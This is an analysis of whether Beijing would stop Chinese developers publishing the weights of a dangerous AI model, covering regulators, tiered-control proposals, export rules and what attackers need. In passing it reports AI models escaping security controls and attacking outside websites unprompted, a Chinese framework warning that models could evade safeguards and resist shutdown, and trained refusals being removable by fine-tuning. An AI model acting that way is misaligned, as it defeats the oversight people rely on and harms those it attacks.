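# Whether the Chinese state would halt the open-weight release of a dangerous AI model

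## Open weights, the Chinese state and what a halt would mean

Chinese companies release many of their strongest AI language models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to an input. In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released a reasoning model that surprised investors and governments abroad. Observers have asked ever since whether Beijing will keep tolerating such releases as the models improve. The question matters most for a model that could do serious harm, because once its weights are public, neither the developer nor the state can control who uses it.

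### What publication gives away

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient of openness, from models that nobody outside the developer can access to models that anyone may download under varying licences. Most Chinese "open-source" models are more precisely open-weight, because the developer publishes the weights but usually not the training data.

The main alternative to publishing the weights is access through an application programming interface, or API. Users send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can refuse a request, cut off a customer, fix a flaw quickly or withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a Chinese report on the risk policy that DeepSeek issued in December 2026, notes that the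 safety filters on the company's servers are not included with the weights. The weights do retain any refusals that the developer trained into the model, but anyone who has the file can weaken them with further training.

DeepSeek's policy therefore treats the two channels separately. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company must test every candidate for open release without its service-level safeguards, since that is how outsiders would run it. Inc. Russia points out that DeepSeek could decline to publish a model's weights and still sell access to it.

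An effective halt has to come before publication, because removing a model after release does little. If a ministry ordered a company to delete a model from Hugging Face, the platform where developers post most open models, the page would disappear but the many copies already downloaded would remain. Meinhardt and colleagues find that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers, and that 63% of the new derivative models posted there in September 2025 were descended from Chinese ones. A derivative can keep much of the original model's ability under a different name, and no central register records who has which models. The licences also make a recall harder, because DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 were released under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which allow anyone to copy and redistribute the files.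 The largest models need very expensive hardware to run at full capacity, which limits who can use them well, but people without that hardware can still store the files for later use.

More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish the weights of capable models, and four of them come up repeatedly. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Its cloud business gives it a reason to keep some of its best versions on its own servers, and it has sometimes done so. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes GLM. The start-ups have less to lose from giving weights away. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they lack the chips to serve many users while training the next model, and that open release brings them attention from investors and recruits.

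### Who could intervene

No single Chinese agency has charge of AI. Several bodies hold powers that touch some part of a model's path from training to publication.

| Body | What it controls | Possible hold on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | The internet, online content, the filing of algorithms and generative AI services | Security assessment before a service opens to the public |
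| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Technology exports | A licence or a prohibition for sending weights abroad |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning and major investment | Safety standards, and favour or disfavour in state plans |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research programmes and research ethics | Ethics rules and project funding |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Telecoms, electronics and software industries | Technical standards and industry supervision |
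| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Policing and cybercrime; intelligence and counter-espionage | Powers over people and networks, more than over models as such |
| Party leadership under Xi Jinping | The political line that all the others follow | An instruction to any of them, or directly to a company |

The commerce ministry has come closest to restricting open weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, including by barring public release. In October the ministry proposed export controls on AI technologies in draft Announcement No. 48. The NDRC has addressed safety more generally. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that the NDRC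 said in early November it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers.

Webster has no doubt that the state can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". The state does seem to have that power, but Webster's claim leaves open which body would use it, on what legal basis, and whether that body would know in time that a release needed stopping.

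### From a required change to a ban

In this report, a dangerous model is one that would substantially help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or build biological or chemical weapons, or one that could escape human control. DeepSeek's policy covers these risks as well as harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour.

That definition depends heavily on the word "substantially", which needs a baseline. For each kind of risk, DeepSeek sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with existing models. It may release a model weaker than the best open-weight model in, say, cyberattack after the ordinary safety assessment. A model that matches or beats the best open model needs further analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the world's leading closed systems, the company may publish the weights only with documented evidence of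 a sufficient safety margin. This is a sensible way to judge how much a release adds to what attackers already have. But the baseline rises as any developer releases stronger models, so a model that would have needed special approval one year may need only the ordinary assessment the next.

Officials worried about a particular model could choose from several measures, the mildest of which is to require changes before release. The developer could remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or strip out an ability. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. Users can often undo a trained refusal, but adding knowledge that the model never acquired is harder.

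Delaying a release gives defenders more time, but the public still gets the same model in the end. Z.ai, for instance, reviewed its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August.

Under staged access, a developer gives the model to chosen organisations first and to others later or never. The American company Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations for defensive security work. An open-weight developer could do the same by serving the model from its own machines for some months before deciding whether to publish the weights.

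Restricting a model to domestic use goes further, and it is hard to combine with open weights because a file that anyone in China can download will be abroad within hours. To keep the model inside the country, officials would have to confine it to an API that checks who the customer is, or let the developer give the weights to approved Chinese firms under contract. Programmers abroad could not tell this from a ban, but the dangerous capability would still be in use inside China.

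The strongest measure is a ban on publication, which keeps the weights from everyone outside the developer. The company could still sell access to the model through its API, so Beijing would give up less by imposing a ban than it might first seem.

Only state action that keeps the weights from being published counts as a halt, though some company decisions can look like one from outside. A company may keep a model closed to make money from it, which is how Webster explains Alibaba's decision to offer the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API. Or it may weaken a model without being ordered to, because it expects trouble from regulators. Such cases are evidence of how companies judge the government's attitude, but much weaker evidence of what the government would do if a company wanted to publish a model that officials thought dangerous.

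### Development, security and the meaning of "control"

Official doctrine gives neither openness nor safety priority. Webster traces this to Xi's 2014 declaration that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to equal emphasis on the two. The formula includes no rule for resolving conflicts between them, as senior officials have admitted. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that finding the balance "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

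Xi gave his fullest statement on AI on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending in person for the first time. In the first of four observations, he called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official English text). In the second, he asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would remain "always under human control". Near the end, he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

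Xi's line on open source is weak evidence of a decision in favour of open weights, though some listeners took it as one. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, calls it a restatement of the status quo, close to a line in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and says he would have expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed to this path. Webster finds the wording in a 2017 national AI plan, which predates the present kind of language model. Kristy Loke, writing in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, gives openness far more importance and reads the speech as the culmination of a long strategy. But she also thinks it hardly matters whether future Chinese AI is released as open weights, since a country can share know-how and infrastructure in other ways. So even on her reading, Xi could block a particular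 model without going back on what he said.

The harder dispute is over "control". Sheehan notes that Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", and that in the 2010s they loosely meant that the state should control the technology and its supply. In the early 2020s, policy documents began to express explicit concern about humans losing control of AI. Officials also use "loss of control" for industrial systems that go wrong. The word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both "safety" and "security", and it has more often referred to public order than to rogue machines.

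In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says she thinks Xi probably meant AI systems running amok when he referred to "loss of control", and that this was his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. She does not conclude that the leadership shares the worries of AI safety researchers abroad. A day earlier, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had described a broader concern about preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

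Two people who attended the same conference came away with different impressions of the system below Xi. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts near the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he found loss of control largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, considers Xi's remarks groundbreaking and describes a growing network of institutes that work on catastrophic risks. They can both be right, since researchers may take up a subject years before regulators enforce any rules on it. A later document somewhat supports Triolo's view. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, says that in September China's standards committee TC260 issued a new version of its AI safety framework, which warned for the first time that the most powerful models could get round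 safeguards and resist being switched off. Such a warning does not in itself give anyone the power to stop a release.

Which models a regulator would stop depends on what "control" means. A regulator concerned with political content might pass a model that gives excellent help with pathogens, as long as it avoids forbidden subjects. One concerned with humans losing control of AI would look for autonomy and deception. One seeking national control of a valuable technology would hold back the best model, whether or not it was dangerous.

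### Three views of what Beijing would do

Some analysts expect the state to stop a dangerous release. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent as Chinese models approached the frontier. Others expect releases to continue, subject to tests and required changes rather than bans. Loke sees little incentive for a blanket ban as long as regulators can manage misuse by narrower means.

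A third view is that Beijing would restrict weights, but mainly to keep a technological advantage. Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards the cyber capabilities of Chinese models as "strategic assets". Catherine Thorbecke argues in her Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that Beijing is not stopping the release of models now but is making clear that it can, which is compatible with this view.

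People disagree partly about whether the state has the means to halt a release. Chinese law regulates AI services and technology exports, but it is unclear whether either set of rules covers a company that only uploads a file. If neither does, a halt would depend largely on informal guidance, the instructions that officials give in meetings and calls without a published order. Officials would also have to learn of the danger before the upload, from tests that someone had run and reported. People who agree on all this may still disagree about what kind of incident, in China or abroad, would persuade leaders to stop open releases when they are a successful industry's best advertisement.

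The motive for a halt is hardest to determine from outside, because a government that fears catastrophe and one that wants to protect its lead would both withhold a dangerous model that is the best in the world. Only the first would withhold a dangerous but second-rate model, and only the second would withhold a harmless model that leads the world.

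## The view that Beijing would stop a dangerous release

Analysts who expect Beijing to stop a dangerous release base their view mainly on how the Communist Party governs. The Party has built close control over information, companies and technology, and publishing a model's weights permanently gives up control of it. Leaders can accept that while the models are mostly useful, but would find it much harder once a model could help someone break into Chinese power grids or ministries. Only a few Chinese companies can train such a model, and the state has leverage over all of them.

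The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 made the question more pressing. The Wire China reported that the 2.8-trillion-parameter model overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding within a day of its announcement. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. People who think Beijing would stop a dangerous release therefore have to explain why officials would treat a later, more dangerous model differently.

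### Why leaders might refuse the risk

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in The Wire China that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, because each open release will spread stronger abilities beyond Beijing's control. A model far behind the frontier gives attackers little they don't already have, and defenders have had months to prepare with better tools. As the gap closes, attackers gain more from a release, and defenders have less time to prepare and less of an advantage in tools.

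Webster considers what might happen if a Chinese company published a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which had found longstanding flaws in widely used software, including the OpenBSD operating system. The United States would gain little, since it already has such a model. But criminals and China's other adversaries could use it to attack critical Chinese systems. If they caused a catastrophe in another country, China's reputation would suffer, and Webster compares the likely recriminations with those over the Covid pandemic. A government that cared only about its own interests would have reason to avoid both outcomes.

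This argument does not depend on fear of dissent. People often assume the Party would clamp down because opponents could use open models to get round censorship and organise a revolt, but Webster thinks this unlikely. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of people online in China has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, whatever model they use, and officials are probably right to feel confident about that system. Those controls do not reach a foreign hacker with a copy of the weights.

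The United States has also set a precedent for restricting dangerous models. It restricted foreign access to Mythos because the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and it asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to selected partners first. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw Beijing where Washington had been in the preceding months, and said that China would have to face the fact that "some models will eventually become dangerous", according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Mark Witzke, a scholar of technology policy at the University of California San Diego, goes a little further, telling Shen (2026) in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* that China may make the same calculation as the United States and find such models too dangerous to release,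 "especially in open form".

The comparison is reasonable, within limits. Washington also wanted its companies to win customers abroad but still intervened. Beijing would have a stronger reason to intervene, because American officials could limit who used a closed model, whereas nobody can limit who uses published weights. But neither Singer nor Witzke predicts a ban. Singer says that Beijing will have to confront the problem, and Witzke describes only what it "may" decide.

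Some prominent people in Chinese AI accept parts of the argument. Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a Hong Kong audience in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in the *People's Daily* in May 2025 that the industry should treat open source and closed source as "two legs" that together would develop the ecosystem and safeguard national security. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, uses Tang's article to argue that China will keep releasing many things openly but may be less willing to share the weights of a frontier model of unprecedented power. The commentary describes a future in which Chinese models overtake American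 ones, so a wish to protect China's lead would explain this reluctance at least as well as fear of an accident.

### The proposals for tiered control

Cheung and Wang make the most developed case that China is moving towards restrictions. They think Beijing supports open weights deliberately, partly because having the weights lets Chinese ministries, banks and the military run a model offline on classified data and means no supplier can cut them off. They expect the state to handle the remaining risk by sorting models into tiers. Companies would release basic capabilities freely, submit frontier capabilities to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models inside China.

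The main Chinese source cited for this scheme is Chen Bing of Nankai University, who presented a version of it in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. Under his proposal, developers would only have to file basic and general-purpose open-source technology with a regulator. "Strategic and frontier" technology would need a security assessment and be subject to substantive export controls. Developers would in principle not open core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only in a limited way within a strictly controlled scope.

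Chen's top tier would in effect stop the release of any model in it. But he sorts technology by its importance to the nation, not by the harm it could do, so a mediocre model that is unusually good at designing toxins might fall outside that tier.

Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, proposes something closer to a rule about danger. In a 2026 paper in the journal *Science and Technology Management Research*, Huang calls on the government to draw up a negative list, meaning a list of what companies may not do, with everything else allowed. The list would bar companies from publishing a model's weights, whatever its leaderboard rank, if someone could use them to find vulnerabilities in computer systems or to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons.

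Huang's list is too broad. Almost any good coding model can find some vulnerabilities, and programmers want it to, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. A joint US and British government analysis, which Webster quotes, rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models well below those of the best American ones, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Read literally, the list would probably have blocked the open release of K3 and most of its competitors. To be usable, the list would need a baseline, like the one in DeepSeek's policy, and somebody would have to measure models against it. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, regulators will get some judgements wrong, and a model that passes a badly set threshold will spread all over the world.

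Cheung and Wang name three other Chinese scholars who want some kind of graded rules: Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, and Zhang Huibin of Southwest University of Political Science and Law. At the same court roundtable, Gu Lingyun, whom Cheung and Wang place at Beijing University, worried that neither developers nor regulators can trace the files once others have modified and shared them.

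Not all of these people support a ban. A scholar can favour tiered rules because they would leave most models unrestricted. Gu also described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, which is a reason to want more of them. In *从代码开源到权重开放*, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei (2026) present open weights as a way for China to offset the American blockade on computing power and speed up the adaptation of domestic chips. They want law, infrastructure and developer communities to turn open weights into a widely shared resource, while keeping the technology under Chinese control.

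### From scholars' proposals to state policy

Cheung and Wang write that Beijing "is converging" on tiered control. Much of their evidence comes from academic articles and scholars' remarks at one roundtable. They add that by late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the logic of tiers to a national audience. They also cite the commerce ministry's talks with companies that summer about limiting their most advanced models.

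Chinese officials consult scholars and use state media to prepare the public for policy changes, so a proposal that appears in both scholarship and state media deserves attention. But scholars also promote ideas that the government never adopts. The court that hosted Chen's talk handles intellectual property and has no say over which models companies publish. The state funded Huang's research through a major project of the National Social Science Fund, but that does not show that it adopted the conclusion. Zhou led the drafting of a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, but neither the national legislature's standing committee nor the State Council, China's cabinet, had asked for it, and its full title labels it an expert draft for suggestions.

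Cheung and Wang acknowledge that the tiered system is still being discussed among legal scholars and in the Party's mouthpiece, that it has not reached legislation, and that security concerns have not yet changed Beijing's decision to support open weights. On that evidence, "converging" was too strong a word in August. Influential people were discussing tiers, and the ministry was considering some kind of limit, but nothing showed that the two were part of one plan.

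Official standards give better evidence of what the state thinks. In September 2025 two bodies under the CAC, the internet regulator, released AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, the predecessor of the version that TC260 issued a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework's drafters, who included experts from Alibaba, Huawei and government-linked institutes, warned that open-source foundation models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". They also warned that extremists might use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that humans might lose control of advanced systems. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to such extreme risks one of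 the most important changes in the document.

The framework is not binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. They have some evidence for this. Four months after the framework's first version, TC260 had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and within another nine months some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. But labels help the authorities manage what people see, and control of political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. A standard on weapons knowledge in open models might therefore take longer.

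The proposed remedies were also mild. To address the misuse of open models, the drafters asked only for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models to the systems built on them. To address weapons risks, they proposed that developers leave sensitive material out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer find the first remedy unsatisfying and judge that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

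Since August the state has moved some way towards tiers. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the commerce ministry's draft of 16 October would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, prohibiting the export of 14 and requiring licences for the other 26. Most AI technologies would remain free to export. This resembles Chen's scheme and makes Cheung and Wang's forecast look better than when they published it. Yet the thresholds for large models measure size and standing. They include training computation of 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, but a small model with specialised training on pathogen data could fall below every threshold.

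### What the prediction assumes

Webster gives a reason to think that officials would often know of a model's danger before its weights are uploaded. The consensus in Silicon Valley is that the leading open Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones, and several Chinese experts told him that if AI produces some extraordinary danger, the Americans will probably meet it first. Officials could then watch what happens in the United States and block the Chinese models about to reach the same level. This works for dangers that come with general progress, but it would not help with a Chinese model that was unusually dangerous for its size, or if Chinese models caught up.

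Officials would also have to judge the danger unacceptable, and they may set the bar high. Webster believes that Xi's pairing of development and security implies some threshold at which the state would step in, but he expects officials to act only when risks they cannot mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational gains. China was already very vulnerable to sabotage and espionage by the United States, so a better hacking tool changes the form of a threat its leaders have long lived with. Producing the Mythos findings also took a skilled team and enormous computing resources at Anthropic, in addition to the model. A senior engineer at Z.ai similarly told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the hardware to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that has it, the United States, already has better models.

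That reasoning is fairly persuasive for cyberattacks, where an attacker gains by running many copies at once. It is weaker for biological weapons, because someone who wants help with a pathogen may need only one copy and a modest number of answers, and could rent the hardware. Webster thinks that even a proof of concept in a laboratory could capture leaders' imaginations and lead to new controls.

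Even then, officials might require changes to the model rather than ban its release. Chinese rules already cover the stages from training data to the finished online service. According to Ding and Anderson, an NDRC official said in November that China intended to build security measures into the development process, which suggests a preference for changing models over withholding them. It is disputed whether such measures would still work once outsiders had the weights, but Webster points out that Chinese officials need only decide that the measures are good enough for China.

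A ban becomes more likely if the milder measures have visibly failed. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to Webster that a major incident could well lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases, though not necessarily all of them.

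## The view that Beijing would keep allowing releases

Analysts who expect releases to continue base their view on what officials have done so far. Webster infers that officials considered the risks they saw in publishing Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 acceptable, since the state has the power to stop a release. He had reasoned the same way in July in the Transpacifica newsletter post *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, after Reuters reported the commerce ministry's meetings with AI companies. The inference is reasonable for those three models, but it assumes that someone in government had examined what the models could do.

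Beijing might keep allowing releases even if officials take the danger seriously. It may gain so much from open weights that it would try other remedies before halting a release, and so act late or ask for a safer version of the model.

### What Beijing gains

The most visible gain is worldwide use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models, found that the share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use among research papers that relied on a single family of models.

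OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That share was down from roughly 61% in the middle of the year, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, but Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row.

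Download totals are less reliable. *The ATOM Report* counted 2.04 billion downloads up to March 2026 for all the open models it tracks. According to Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026), Hugging Face reported in August that Qwen alone had passed 3 billion in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These counts can't be measuring the same thing. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, a Chinese news report from July 2026, cites Hugging Face's spring report, which put the Chinese share of downloads at 41%. Even on that more modest figure, Chinese models were ahead of American ones.

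Beijing hopes to turn this use into influence, especially in developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up a decade earlier to finance poorer countries before Washington offered an alternative. The bank had to arrange loans, whereas anyone can already download the models. Cheung and Wang also quote Zhang Huibin's prediction that countries which take the models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

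Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares this to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which China financed on terms few competitors could match. A government can keep a downloaded model for ever, but it will also want the next one, and Sharma thinks that need gives the supplier power. So far the dependence is weak, since a ministry could retrain on an American model within months, but it extends to rich countries too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten used some government funding to build Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3.

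The US government has made Chinese open-weight models more attractive. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fable did not return until 1 July. A few days after the order, President Macron of France warned American leaders about the damage they would do if they could "turn off the switch" overnight. The National Law Review notes that the US cannot cut off access to downloadable Chinese models in this way. Beijing would weaken this advantage if it began withholding weights itself.

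Chinese chipmakers also benefit, because they can tune their products to a popular model once they have its weights. According to Sharma, eight of them had DeepSeek's latest model running on their chips the day it came out in spring 2026. But the advantage is small, since moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days.

People disagree more about whether open weights relieve China's shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, cites an estimate that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion, still far below the American figure.

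Open release could help Chinese developers in two ways. They can build on one another's models instead of starting from scratch, as DeepSeek did when it trained a smaller reasoning model on top of Qwen. Users elsewhere can also run the models on their own chips, which frees the developer's chips for training. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) accept the first benefit but reject the second as the main reason for openness. They cite spare capacity in Chinese data centres, and they argue that if scarcity were the reason, Alibaba would have kept its models closed, since it has more computing power than any other Chinese company. Instead, it has released more models openly than anyone else in China. But Alibaba has also withheld some of its best models, and ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, so the behaviour of the richest companies doesn't show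 whether scarcity is the main reason.

Finally, open weights benefit Beijing at home by letting government agencies run a model offline on data they would never send to an outside company. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had already built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

### What a halt would cost

Beijing could keep some of these gains without letting anyone publish weights. A developer could give the weights privately to ministries and chipmakers, and DeepSeek has reportedly already installed models on the premises of public-sector clients. Foreign use and outside developers' improvements depend much more on publication.

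Even those gains come from a long series of releases, whereas officials would decide on one model at a time. If a company trained a model that was unusually good at designing toxins, the state could block it and lose little, because foreign developers would keep using other Chinese models. In *AI Under Heaven*, Colville considers Xi's wording on open source broad enough to allow such a block.

China would lose much more by blocking a release when the danger comes from a general ability. A model that can find and exploit flaws in software is usually also a very good programmer, and its successors will be better at both. If officials blocked one such model, they would have to block almost every stronger one or explain why they had changed their minds. Foreign developers would then have good reason to stop relying on Chinese models. The argument that Beijing would keep allowing releases is therefore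 much stronger when the danger is cyberattack than when it is specialised biological or chemical knowledge.

Kotasthane and colleagues think China's openness will last because several independent factors support it, including low training costs, prestige, cloud sales and the downward pressure that cheap models put on American companies' prices. They also argue that Beijing would find it impractical to restrict releases until the industry had consolidated from hundreds of developers to perhaps five or eight large firms, and expensive until foreign customers depended too heavily on Chinese cloud services to leave. They expect graduated restrictions from about late 2028.

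The commerce ministry published its draft export controls ten weeks after the paper appeared, so officials evidently did not wait for the market to consolidate before preparing to intervene. The draft may still leave room for most releases. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry has promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports involving open-source AI.

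### When officials would act

Webster predicted in August 2026 that officials would curb open releases only if developers could not modify the model to reduce the risk enough and the remaining risk outweighed the benefits to China.

The first condition lets officials approve a worrying model by requiring changes before its release. Companies have begun making such changes. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Tencent did with Hy4, after the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. No public order required either change, so these cases show only what companies expect officials to want. Officials might not accept similar changes as sufficient for a much more capable model.

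To judge the second condition, officials must estimate how much a release would add to the dangers China already faces. Webster thinks it might add little, because China has long been exposed to American sabotage and espionage, and Chinese defenders are working to protect the most important systems.

This argument is convincing about the United States, which has better models of its own, but less convincing about criminal groups and smaller states, to whom a strong open model might give something they lacked. The commerce ministry appears to worry about these groups. The Straits Times reports that when the ministry proposed the export controls, its spokesperson cited the risk that "non-state actors or malicious entities" would attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. China's existing exposure to American spies will not reassure an official who is worried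 about such attackers.

### What an attacker needs besides the model

Webster also argues that a model does little by itself, as the effort behind the Mythos findings showed. A Chinese release would create a new threat only if someone with the skill, computing power and desire to attack China is held back solely by the quality of existing open models. Webster is unsure whether such attackers exist ("Maybe and maybe not").

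The Z.ai engineer who spoke to Cheung and Wang was more certain that hardware requirements prevent almost everyone from running such models. The engineer's company benefits from open release, but the engineer is right about the hardware. Webster says the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

That barrier is lower than it looks. Attackers do not always need the largest model, because developers can train small models to imitate big ones. DeepSeek trained models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters to imitate the reasoning of R1, which has 671 billion, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that some Chinese model families include versions light enough for a phone. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who found that small models could handle most routine steps in automated work at between a tenth and a thirtieth of the cost. However, a small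 model may be able to handle routine steps long before it can find an unknown flaw in an operating system.

Attackers can also rent computing power. A criminal group that makes millions from ransoms could afford to pay a cloud company to run a large model for a week. Cloud companies can check their customers' identities and watch for abuse, but an attacker can choose a careless company or use stolen accounts.

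Running a model is becoming cheaper, too. Many Chinese developers now use a design that activates only part of the model for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, which greatly reduces the computation per answer. According to Luong, by January 2026 its successor, Kimi K2.5, cost $1.20 per million tokens, a quarter of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the two had the same score on a combined index of benchmarks.

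Attackers may need less skill as models learn to do more by themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped security controls and attacked outside websites with no human attacker directing them. These incidents suggest that a model can supply some of the expertise, though they are not evidence about cheap hardware, because the models were running on their developers' own computers.

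Hackers are already using Chinese open models. Ding and Anderson report that the security firm CrowdStrike found in October that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. It is unclear how much the model helped or whether the attackers needed it. The engineer's argument is a reasonable defence of releasing Kimi K3 in 2026, but it weakens each year as the same abilities fit into smaller and cheaper models.

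### Watching the United States first

Webster's last reason is that Beijing gets a warning if new dangers appear in American models first. Officials could then block a Chinese model, or they could require the safeguards that had worked in the United States and let the release continue. Either way, they have little reason to stop a release before trouble appears abroad.

This works only if someone recognises the danger in an American model, and Beijing responds, before a Chinese company publishes a comparable one. If the gap is six months, both steps must be finished within that time. Writing formal rules could easily take most of it. Reuters reported the commerce ministry's meetings on 7 July 2026, and the public consultation on the resulting draft ran until 15 November. A telephone call to the company would be far quicker, if someone senior had already decided the danger was real.

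In some fields the gap is much shorter than average. Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 in front-end coding little more than a month after Fable 5 was released. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's outputs. If he was right, such copying makes the abilities of Chinese models easier to predict but leaves Beijing less time to act on the prediction.

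Some dangers also emerge only after months of use, when people give a model better tools or train it further. By then Chinese companies may have published models with the same ability, and a warning from the United States would come too late to stop their release. The commerce ministry's draft does not try to recall published weights. ChinaTalk reports that the draft exempts technology already public, which gives companies a reason to hurry to release their largest models before the rules become final.

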